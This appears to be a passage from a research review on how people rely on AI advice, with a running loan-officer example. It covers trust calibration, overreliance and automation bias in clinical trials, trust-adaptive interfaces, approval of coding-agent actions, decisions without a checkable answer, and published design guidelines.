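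Officers who always follow the model also get little practice at judging applications, so they may do worse when the model is unavailable or the bank starts offering a new type of loan. The rule doesn't account for this effect because it uses RSR and RAIR measured over a single period.

It also doesn't allow for *drift*, a change in the AI's accuracy over time, for example because the economy has changed. If the new model's accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, a bank that always followed it would lose 15 right decisions in every 100. Officers who kept behaving as they did with interface B would lose only about 6.5, and the bank might notice the problem from their overrides. But overriding is a poor safeguard if it loses 7.5 right decisions in every 100 while the model is working well. The bank could detect drift with fewer wrong decisions by having officers decide a small random sample of applications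 without the model.

### What experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the *meta-analysis*, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, mentioned at the start of this report. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together.

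The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which side that was:

| Stronger side when working alone | People with AI compared with that side |
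|---|---|
| AI | −0.54 |
| People | +0.46 |

One team used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own answer.

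That is plausible, but the break-even rule suggests that people's tendency to keep their own answers could produce some of the same pattern. If only the AI is right on 20 cases and only the people are right on 10, people with an RSR of 80% and a RAIR of 50% make two fewer correct decisions than the AI. If the numbers are reversed, the same people, with the same ability to tell good advice from bad, make one more correct decision than they would alone.

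The meta-analysis found that showing the AI's confidence or an explanation had no significant effect on this comparison. The researchers therefore think their colleagues should pay less attention to these features and more to how the task is divided between the person and the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average result was positive but far from significant.

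A later synthesis by the same team covers generative AI, such as language models, and draws on almost entirely different experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the experiments with the most unusual results, but remains significant.

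This time, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone, as one would expect if explanations persuade people to follow an AI that performs better than they do. The researchers treat both findings as hypotheses for new experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

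AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an AI from another company check 30 more. The second AI agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include, and the disagreements were over papers it couldn't open. These checks are reassuring, but they covered few papers.

Both averages support the break-even rule's warning that adding a person to a stronger AI often lowers accuracy. But a bank can't tell from them whether this will happen with its own model and officers, because the results varied greatly between experiments and the tasks that researchers choose may not resemble ordinary work.

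### When the person and the AI share the same evidence

An AI's advice is less useful if it rests on facts the person has already considered. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant once missed a payment, which on its own makes default three times as likely as repayment. She also knows that he has banked with her branch for 20 years, which on its own makes repayment four times as likely as default. Together, the two facts make the odds 4 to 3 in favour of repayment, so she would approve the loan.

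The model recommends refusal based only on the missed payment. If she treats its recommendation as new evidence, she counts the missed payment twice. Her odds then become 9 to 4 in favour of default, and she refuses a loan she should have approved. Psychologists and economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of a person who combines her own evidence with an AI's. It has two main ingredients besides the strength of each side's evidence. *Overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, from 0 to 1. *Trust* here is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount. If she ignores the overlap completely, the AI makes her less accurate whenever its evidence is weaker than:

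strength of her own evidence × (trust + 2 × overlap − 2) ÷ trust

If she is right 76% of the time alone and the overlap is 0.9, giving the AI full weight will make her less accurate when the AI's accuracy is below about 74%. At half weight, that threshold falls to about 71%. Trusting the AI less than seems warranted can therefore protect her from counting evidence twice. But she also makes less use of a strong AI, so the AI alone outperforms the pair at a lower AI accuracy. With this much overlap and full trust, the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is between about 74% and 77%.

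Based on the model, Kong and colleagues recommend withholding a weak AI's advice, showing a mid-range AI's advice, and letting a strong AI decide alone. They also recommend training AI systems to supply what people lack, since reducing the overlap between the AI and the person can make the pair more accurate even if the AI itself is no better.

They applied the model to an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. The usable data came from 315 people.

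| | With GPT-4o | With Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| People with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |

People with GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. People with the weaker Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

The researchers then simulated a rule that decided each disagreement for people by choosing the answer more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and how often the AI got that question right in repeated attempts. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for real people, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than people.

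These results fit the break-even rule. With the stronger AI, people lost accuracy by overriding it too often. The simulated rule came close to simply following GPT-4o and still didn't beat it. With the weaker AI, people apparently noticed things in its answers that the rule couldn't take into account. A general message to trust the AI more might have helped people using the stronger AI and hurt those using the weaker one.

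The simulated design can't be used as it stands, because an assistant has no measure of how often it gets a new question right. The data are also a weak test of the warning about shared evidence. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and people gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight. At those values, the formula predicts no harm from even a very weak AI. The overlap may be much higher in a bank, where the officer and the model use the same file.

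### Adapting the interface to a person's trust

One way to support both case-level and system-level calibration is to intervene only when a person's trust becomes very low or very high. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested such *trust-adaptive interventions* on people answering school science questions and on doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. Each participant worked through 30 cases. For each case, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

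These ratings predicted what people did on the next case. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers responded to each kind of trust differently:

- **Trust below 5.** The AI added a short explanation supporting its answer.
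- **Trust above 8.** The AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. In a separate test on science questions, people instead had to wait ten seconds before deciding.

Showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, depending on the task, and showing counter-explanations when trust was high reduced it by 19% to 36%. Inappropriate reliance was the rate of following wrong advice plus the rate of rejecting correct advice, so both rates count equally even if one kind of mistake is much more common. These figures cover only disagreements at moments of low or high trust, and the improvements across all disagreements were generally smaller.

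The forced pause also reduced overreliance. Showing explanations selectively worked better than showing them all the time, and showing supporting explanations on every case made doctors' decisions less accurate.

A final experiment used a real language model, with 30 people in each group. The table again covers disagreements at moments of low or high trust.

| | No intervention | Trust-adaptive |
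|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 58% | 68% |
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Followed wrong advice when trust was high | 56% | 42% |

These improvements are large, but the groups were small. An intervention on one case can also change a person's trust on later ones, so the moments of low trust in the two groups may not have involved similar people or questions.

The thresholds also treat high trust as a problem in itself. That made sense in the diagnosis task, where doctors were right 74% of the time alone and the simulated AI about 71%. But an officer who rates her trust in a 95%-accurate model at 9 out of 10 is well calibrated. If the interface shows her arguments against the model whenever her trust is that high, she may override it more often than the break-even rule would justify. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that high trust may be less of a concern when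 the AI is much more accurate than the person. A bank could compare trust with the model's measured accuracy on the type of application being reviewed, and intervene only when the two differ widely.

### Estimating trust without asking

Few officers would put up with rating their trust after every application. The researchers therefore tried to estimate it from what had happened so far. One method keeps a running score between −1 and 1:

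new score = r × (1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − r) × old score

The number *r* sets how quickly the score reacts. If *r* is 0.3 and the score starts at 0, two right answers raise the score to 0.51, and one wrong answer then lowers it to about 0.06.

None of the five methods for estimating trust worked well. Their estimates had correlations of 0.25 to 0.51 with people's own ratings, and none scored above 0.5 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well they detected low or high trust. An interface based on them would often present arguments against the AI when the person was already doubtful, or fail to help when she needed it. Four of the methods also require knowing whether earlier answers were right, which a bank won't find out for years.

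In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tried to monitor both people's trust in a chatbot and the chatbot's trustworthiness while people worked. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, for a total of 144 recorded steps. The software scored trust and trustworthiness from 0 to 1. It estimated trust mostly from whether the person accepted each answer and partly from ratings, and it estimated trustworthiness from a hidden researcher's notes on the chatbot's good and bad answers. If the scores differed by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the software reported too much or too little trust and displayed a message.

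In all 15 sessions, the software reported too little trust before anyone had asked the chatbot a question. It had set the chatbot's first score at 0.925, a system-level figure taken from the underlying model's result on a test of general knowledge, while people's first scores averaged 0.658. But that test doesn't measure how well a chatbot analyses a legal dispute, which was the task here, so people may have been right to be cautious.

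The timing of the updates also caused false alarms. In one legal session, the researcher introduced a flaw that lowered the chatbot's score to 0.49. The participant had not yet seen the flawed answer and still had a score of 0.88, so the software reported too much trust. The participant's score fell after they read the answer.

The messages had little effect. When the software reported too much trust and showed only its standard warning to check the output, the person's trust score didn't change in 21 of 26 steps. Correcting an answer narrowed the gap between the person's score and the chatbot's in all six cases of too much trust, but this is weak evidence that corrections help people, because the software automatically raised the chatbot's score after each correction.

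Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of the software and draw no general conclusions about users. They recommend that a future version start from evidence about the current task, or report nothing until it has enough evidence. They also recommend that it track why the scores differ, since a single number can't show whether the person misjudged the chatbot or the chatbot got worse.

### Is it right to manage people's trust?

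Both systems monitor how people feel about an AI and try to change how they act. The main objection is that the interface chooses its arguments based on the person's attitude, when it should choose them based on the case. If two officers review the same application and recommendation but one trusts the model less, one could see an argument for the recommendation and the other an argument against it, and neither would know what the other had seen.

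The objection is strongest when an intervention is meant to raise trust. A company that sells an AI has an interest in persuading doubtful users, whose doubts may be justified. One intervention that Srinivasan and Thomason tested at low trust was a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't improve decisions, and because it was false, it would have been hard to defend even if it had.

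They say that such systems should not manipulate people or misrepresent the AI's beliefs, and that designers should tell users when an AI is modelling their trust. They also point out that more information doesn't always improve decisions, as their own results with constant explanations show. Human advisers likewise explain more when a client looks doubtful.

Telling an officer that the system is adapting to her meets only part of the objection, because she still can't tell what it has left out. A button that reveals the arguments for and against every recommendation would let her check. A pause is easier to justify than a selected argument, since it gives her time to think without pushing her towards either answer. But the pause should depend on the application as well as on her trust, or the officers who have correctly learned that the model is good will wait the most.

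## Do the findings hold in professional work and for decisions without a clear right answer?

Most experiments on appropriate reliance test people who don't do the task for a living. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people, many of them crowd workers who do short online tasks for small payments. Seven studies used a simulated AI, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

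A loan officer knows her task, answers for her mistakes and works with the same model for months. Any of these differences could change how she relies on it.

### What a short online experiment can distort

In the maze studies, people overrelied on the AI less when more money was at stake. Crowd workers usually have little at stake. A loan officer has more, but her queue of files could make her check the AI's advice less.

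The AI's error rate matters too, because researchers often make half of its recommendations wrong. Suppose a warning leads people to follow 45% of wrong recommendations instead of 60%, and 85% of correct ones instead of 90%. The table shows the results for 100 yes-or-no decisions.

| | Half of the advice is wrong | 5% of the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong recommendations rejected | 7.5 | 0.75 |
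| Extra correct recommendations rejected | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Change in right decisions | +5 | −4 |

The same warning appears to help in the experiment but does harm at the bank. Someone who sees an error in every second case also has more reason to keep checking than someone who sees one in every 20.

Simulated errors can differ from real ones. Errors picked at random have no pattern for people to learn, and those that researchers write may be easier to spot than a good model's mistakes. Study sessions are also short, and Raees and Papangelis note that few researchers have tracked how reliance develops over time.

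These distortions don't all bias the results in the same direction, so we can't correct for them by assuming that professionals do somewhat better or worse than crowd workers, and we need studies of professionals instead.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got recommendations without errors, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

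Doctors who got the flawed recommendations scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

Training in AI did not fully protect these doctors from its mistakes. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether flawed advice made doctors do worse than they would have alone.

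*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy in a larger trial. Seventy-two doctors judged six cases with a newer version of ChatGPT, whose advice was again wrong on three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's system-level accuracy on a standard test and a case-level accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged the judgements of three other language models. Doctors who saw both additions scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

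The researchers tested the additions only as a pair. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it varied from case to case. But it may work less well in a real clinic, because the researchers planted the errors in the study. Other models might easily detect a planted error but miss a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, because they make it too.

### Does experience protect people?

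*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right rating when the suggestion was right | Right rating when it was wrong |
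|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The run of ten good suggestions may have contributed to these mistakes, as the assistant's good record did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The table has no column for radiologists working alone, so it doesn't show how many of them the suggestions caused.

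*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI that looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 readings without it and 14 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

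The last result came from too few readers to prove that experts are unaffected by bad advice, and the mammogram experiment suggests they are affected. But both experiments found the largest effect among beginners, so studies of lay people may exaggerate how often specialists follow bad advice on tasks they know well. Those studies may still predict fairly well how trainees would behave.

### Do explanations and the order of opinions matter to experts?

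Experts might benefit more from an explanation than lay people, because they know enough to check it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Their participants were 101 American radiologists with an average of 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

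| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | Matched a correct diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (top of the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

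Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the model's errors. That fits the comparison with the list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the model's wrong answer about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Those who saw the reasoning matched the model's correct answers somewhat more often, and the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step.

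The researchers checked the effect of this last difference in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But the advantage was no longer significant when they compared only the cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations help experts reject bad advice, and its result resembles what Bansal and colleagues found with lay people.

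The poor result for the list is more striking because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. Radiologists nevertheless rated the three formats as about equally helpful.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether doctors should give their own analysis before seeing the AI's. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and pointed out where the two differed. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. Doctors with only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%.

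Doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to the patient, than doctors who decided first. This fits the break-even rule, since the AI was more accurate than the doctors and deciding first encourages people to keep their own answers. When the doctors who decided first then consulted the AI, their scores for these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

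The trial also revealed a problem that had not appeared in earlier experiments where people decided first. When doctors went first, they pasted their answers into the system before it produced an analysis that was meant to be independent. In a sample of these cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI seems to have anchored on the doctor's answers. Agreement from an AI that has already seen the doctor's answer is weaker evidence that the answer is right, and it may falsely reassure the doctor. Designers can avoid this by withholding the person's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

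Outside medicine, controlled evidence from professionals is scarcer. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 industrial decision-makers answer questions about factory data with either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. The chatbot took less mental effort, especially on simple tasks, but neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions. The researchers asked participants how willing they would be to rely on each tool, but did not measure whether participants followed wrong answers.

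### Systems in daily use

Even trials with doctors usually give them a finished written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that doctors in a consultation are still gathering information while they form their ideas. Studies of deployed systems come closer to these conditions, but researchers can rarely control who uses the AI or find out which of its answers were right.

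The largest is a study of the German breast-screening programme by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists, who chose for each examination whether to use the AI. Two radiologists read every examination. The AI supported them in two ways:

- **Normal tag.** The software labelled examinations that it considered highly unsuspicious, and radiologists saw the label before they read the images.
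- **Safety net.** When the software considered an examination highly suspicious, it said nothing until the radiologist had read the images and found no problem. Then it displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and asked her to reconsider.

The safety net combines deciding first with selective advice. It alerts a radiologist only when she disagrees with a confident AI. Radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group, or about one in 117. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

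Radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. So a design that rarely interrupts people can apparently work at scale. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and tended to use it on examinations that were more often normal. The researchers adjusted these results for differences between the groups but, without a randomised trial, could not rule out others. Some of the researchers also work for Vara, which makes the software.

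We can't calculate RAIR or RSR from these results because radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and women who aren't recalled don't get the tests that would show whether the alert was right. The normal tag is even harder to assess. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 on unclassified ones. They may have been sensibly saving effort on easy images or looking less carefully because of the label.

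Similarly, an AI assistant in Nairobi clinics checks clinicians' notes in the background and interrupts only when it detects a likely serious problem. Korom and colleagues studied it across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). According to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, took part in the study.

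Professionals can also notice bad advice without a special interface. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied workers who decide which calls to a child-welfare hotline need investigation (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Because of a technical fault, the software sometimes displayed a wrong risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Information from the call itself probably helped them. The crowd workers in most experiments see only what the AI has seen, so they have less chance to show such judgement.

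Field studies can also miss overreliance. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They trained software to identify, from the doctors' notes, which doctors had received the assessments, and it did little better than chance. The researchers call this compelling evidence against copying. The result does make wholesale copying unlikely, but a doctor who adopted one wrong diagnosis in 50 might leave no detectable pattern.

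More trust over time doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, either. *Missing Pieces*, a 2025 study by Rex Chen and colleagues, followed gig drivers who used an AI tool that recommended work schedules. Their trust depended on their first impression of the tool's accuracy and on later experience, and it rose when the tool expressed uncertainty in terms that suited their planning. This finding is about trust, so it doesn't show whether drivers got better at rejecting bad schedules.

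### When the employer decides how much to rely

Participants in experiments are usually free to reject the AI's advice, but employees may not be. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 graphic designers at a Japanese company that makes online advertisements. Software scores each advertisement on its predicted performance, and designers must keep revising until theirs scores higher than the project's best current advertisement. They typically finish about nine designs a day.

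Some designers trusted the score because it was less subject to personal taste, but others didn't, and one lost all faith in it when an exploding Earth scored highly in a campaign aimed at women. All of them still had to reach the target score. One designer stopped trying to maximise the score and aimed only to pass, after noticing that high scores didn't reliably lead to good results. Another accepted any passing score because there was no time to do more.

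Lee and See's account, in which trust leads to reliance if circumstances allow, is compatible with this. Here people relied on the score mostly because of the rule and the deadline, and trust affected only how far they went beyond the minimum. A better explanation or confidence display would have had little effect on whether they followed the score, though several designers wanted explanations so that they could revise faster. Ten of the 12 designers complained about spending time on small adjustments to reach the target.

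The score also helped them defend their choices. When the sales team asked why they had chosen an image, they could say it had a winning score. A loan officer may have the same incentive to follow a model. If her manager asks about every override but never about a recommendation she followed, following the model is safer for her even when she thinks it is wrong.

These are interviews, so they show how people explain their reliance, not how often it was appropriate. Most of the researchers also work for the company that developed the software, although the designers described its faults freely.

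### Approving an agent's actions

An *AI agent* carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. Each time, the person can follow the AI or override it, but they may get dozens of requests in an hour.

People seem to stop judging these cases one by one as they gain experience. Anthropic reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each action to supervising generally and stepping in when something looked wrong.

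Whether that is appropriate reliance depends on which actions they stopped, and the figures don't show this. An approval rate, like an agreement rate, can be high because the agent is good or because nobody is reading. RAIR and RSR don't help either, because they require a person's own first answer, and someone who approves a command has usually not thought of one.

The cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests why people give up checking. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and two of the actions are harmful. At ten seconds each, reading the requests takes 33 minutes, and 99% of them are harmless. If the agent asked only about actions that are hard to undo, there might be ten requests, including the two harmful ones. Reading them would take less than two minutes, and one in five should be refused. The German safety net kept alerts rare in a similar way.

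This works only if the software can identify the dangerous actions. It also treats each action separately, although harm can come from a combination. A person might reasonably let an agent open a customer file and later let it send an email, without realising the email contains the file. For agents, the right unit to judge may be a plan or a finished piece of work instead of a single action.

### Decisions without a known right answer

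In the decisions discussed so far, someone could in principle say whether the AI was right. Benk and Sokol argue that many important decisions have no answer that could be checked this way, and that researchers are wrong to treat them as a matter of calibrating trust.

In one thought experiment, a hiker reaches a fork in a trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, and the hiker takes it, but it has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. By the usual definition, the hiker relied on the tool appropriately, since the recommendation was correct. But the length of the path may have been the wrong thing to ask about. The hiker could have waited, turned back or called someone with more experience.

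Benk and Sokol distinguish *small-world* problems, in which the possible outcomes are known and the probabilities are known or could be discovered, from *large-world* problems, in which people can't list all the relevant outcomes or aren't sure what they want. Calibrating trust, they argue, makes three assumptions that suit only small worlds:

- **A known answer.** To say that someone trusted an AI too much, we have to know how often it was right.
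- **A stable standard.** The AI must not change what the person wants. If a financial assistant persuades a cautious saver to value growth, she may end up satisfied with advice that she would once have called bad.
- **A fixed problem.** The goals and options must be settled. An officer who can only approve or refuse a loan may never consider offering a smaller one.

An AI could help with a decision at three levels. It could recommend an option, help people choose how to decide (for example, by following a rule or asking an expert), or help them work out their goals and options. Relying on an AI's recommendation is one of several ways to decide. When an experiment measures only whether people accept the recommendation, the researchers have already set the goals, the options and the way of deciding.

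One reply, from decision theory, is that Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark needs only probabilities and a payoff for each outcome, so it can handle a great deal of uncertainty without anyone knowing the right answer in advance. On this view, the hiker's problem is that the tool's designers left shelter and safety out of the payoffs, and they could add them.

Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only after someone has done the hard part of listing the outcomes and deciding how much each one matters. The hiker doesn't yet know what to consider. They also discuss a 2025 paper by Hullman, Kale and Hartline, which found that experiments often fail to specify the decision participants face. Hullman and colleagues argue that such experiments can describe what people do but can't establish that they decided badly. Benk and Sokol argue that this standard excludes the decisions that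 matter most.

Hullman and colleagues seem right that nobody can measure overreliance without a way to say what would count as a better decision. Benk and Sokol are right that a decision without such a standard can still be important, and that designing for it can still be useful. They propose judging how people reached a decision instead of how it turned out, but this alternative is untested. They also admit that if the hiker suffered a head injury, few people would call the choice a success, however sound the reasoning.

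In practice, one piece of work often contains both kinds of question:

| Work | Someone can check the answer, at least later | The answer depends on goals or on unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Will this applicant repay? | Should the bank lend to people with no credit history? |
| Breast screening | Is there a cancer? | Is it worth finding one that might never cause harm? |
| Advertising | Which version will get more clicks? | Which version suits the brand? |
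| Legal work | Does the cited case exist? | Should the client settle? |
| Coding with an agent | Will this command delete the database? | Is this the right program to build? |

RAIR, RSR and calibrated confidence apply to the questions in the middle column. But an 80% confidence score has no clear meaning for questions in the right-hand column, because there is no set of past cases in which such answers turned out to be right 80% of the time.

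The German screening study raises both a question with a clear right answer and one without. Radiologists with AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and in some women never would. A laboratory can check whether the AI was right that abnormal cells were present, but whether finding them was good for the woman depends on how she weighs a possible future cancer against treatment she may not need.

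People also sometimes disagree about which judgments to leave to the AI. Most of the Japanese designers relied on the software's score for how effective an advertisement would be and judged its appearance themselves. One of the most experienced thought the two inseparable, since designers adjust the appearance to make an advertisement effective.

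## How can the findings be turned into design guidance for a particular system?

A bank can't simply copy an interface that worked in an experiment, because its model, its officers and their mistakes will differ from those in the experiment. Published results can help it decide which designs are worth testing, but it then has to find out whether they work for its own officers and applications.

### What each result allows a designer to conclude

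Suppose the bank tests a new screen, and one of the usual measures improves.

| Improvement | What the bank can conclude | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Higher trust ratings | Officers think better of the model | Whether the model deserves it, and whether officers decide differently |
| Higher RAIR | Officers accept more correct advice that contradicts them | Whether they also accept more wrong advice |
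| Higher RSR | Officers keep more of their right answers | Whether they also keep more of their wrong ones |
| Higher final accuracy | More decisions are right | Whether officers judge better or just follow a good model more often |
| Higher ratings for ease or satisfaction | Officers like the screen more | Whether they decide better |

When the measures conflict, the bank should judge by the final decisions, giving more weight to costlier mistakes, and use the other measures to work out what changed. If accuracy rises but RSR falls, officers are probably following a good model more often. That is fine if the bank only wants more correct decisions, but not if it employs the officers to catch the model's errors. If RAIR and RSR both rise but accuracy barely moves, the officers' decisions probably differ from the model's too rarely for better judgement to matter much.

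If decisions improve while trust or satisfaction falls, the bank can usually keep the new screen. Keeping it would be a mistake if officers are free to ignore the model, because they could stop using it and lose the improvement.

A good usability score can't make up for worse decisions. In *Measuring What Matters*, a framework for evaluating AI home-search tools, Nkoom (2026) points out that an interface could score 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where the average is 68, and still lead people to rely on the AI too much. Nkoom suggests tracking how often people act on recommendations unchanged and how often they open the explanations, and treats high acceptance with few opened explanations as the most reliable numerical sign of a problem. That seems too strong, because the same pattern would appear if the recommendations were excellent and people had learned not to waste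 time checking them.

### What the published guidelines recommend

Microsoft has published some of the most detailed advice on reliance. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived three design goals from the barriers to appropriate reliance that they had observed in several studies. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI* sets out these goals in a framework for product teams:

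- **Realistic mental models.** Users understand what the AI can do, what mistakes it makes and how often.
- **Signals to verify.** The interface makes it easy to spot mistakes, for example by marking uncertain passages.
- **Easier verification.** Users can check an answer with little effort, for example by opening its source.

Realistic mental models mainly help users calibrate their reliance on a system as a whole. Microsoft links the goal of building these models to its older HAX guidelines for human-AI interaction, which cover explaining what a system can do, how well it does it and why it behaves as it does. Signals and easier verification help users calibrate their reliance in each case. Google's People + AI Guidebook similarly aims for users to know when to trust a prediction and when to apply their own judgement.

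Microsoft's framework begins with a risk assessment. The team considers how often the AI makes mistakes, how hard those mistakes are to detect, what harm they could do and how much the users know about the task. Microsoft suggests imagining the news headline that might appear if users relied on the product too much, such as "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data."

The risk assessment covers only overreliance, so a team that used it alone wouldn't learn how much correct advice its users reject. Rejecting good advice rarely makes the news, but it can cost a company as much as following bad advice. The assessment is a poor starting point when the AI is far more accurate than its users.

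Microsoft wrote its framework for generative AI that draws on a reliable source, such as a company database, so the framework's advice on checking answers is less useful for predictions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan.

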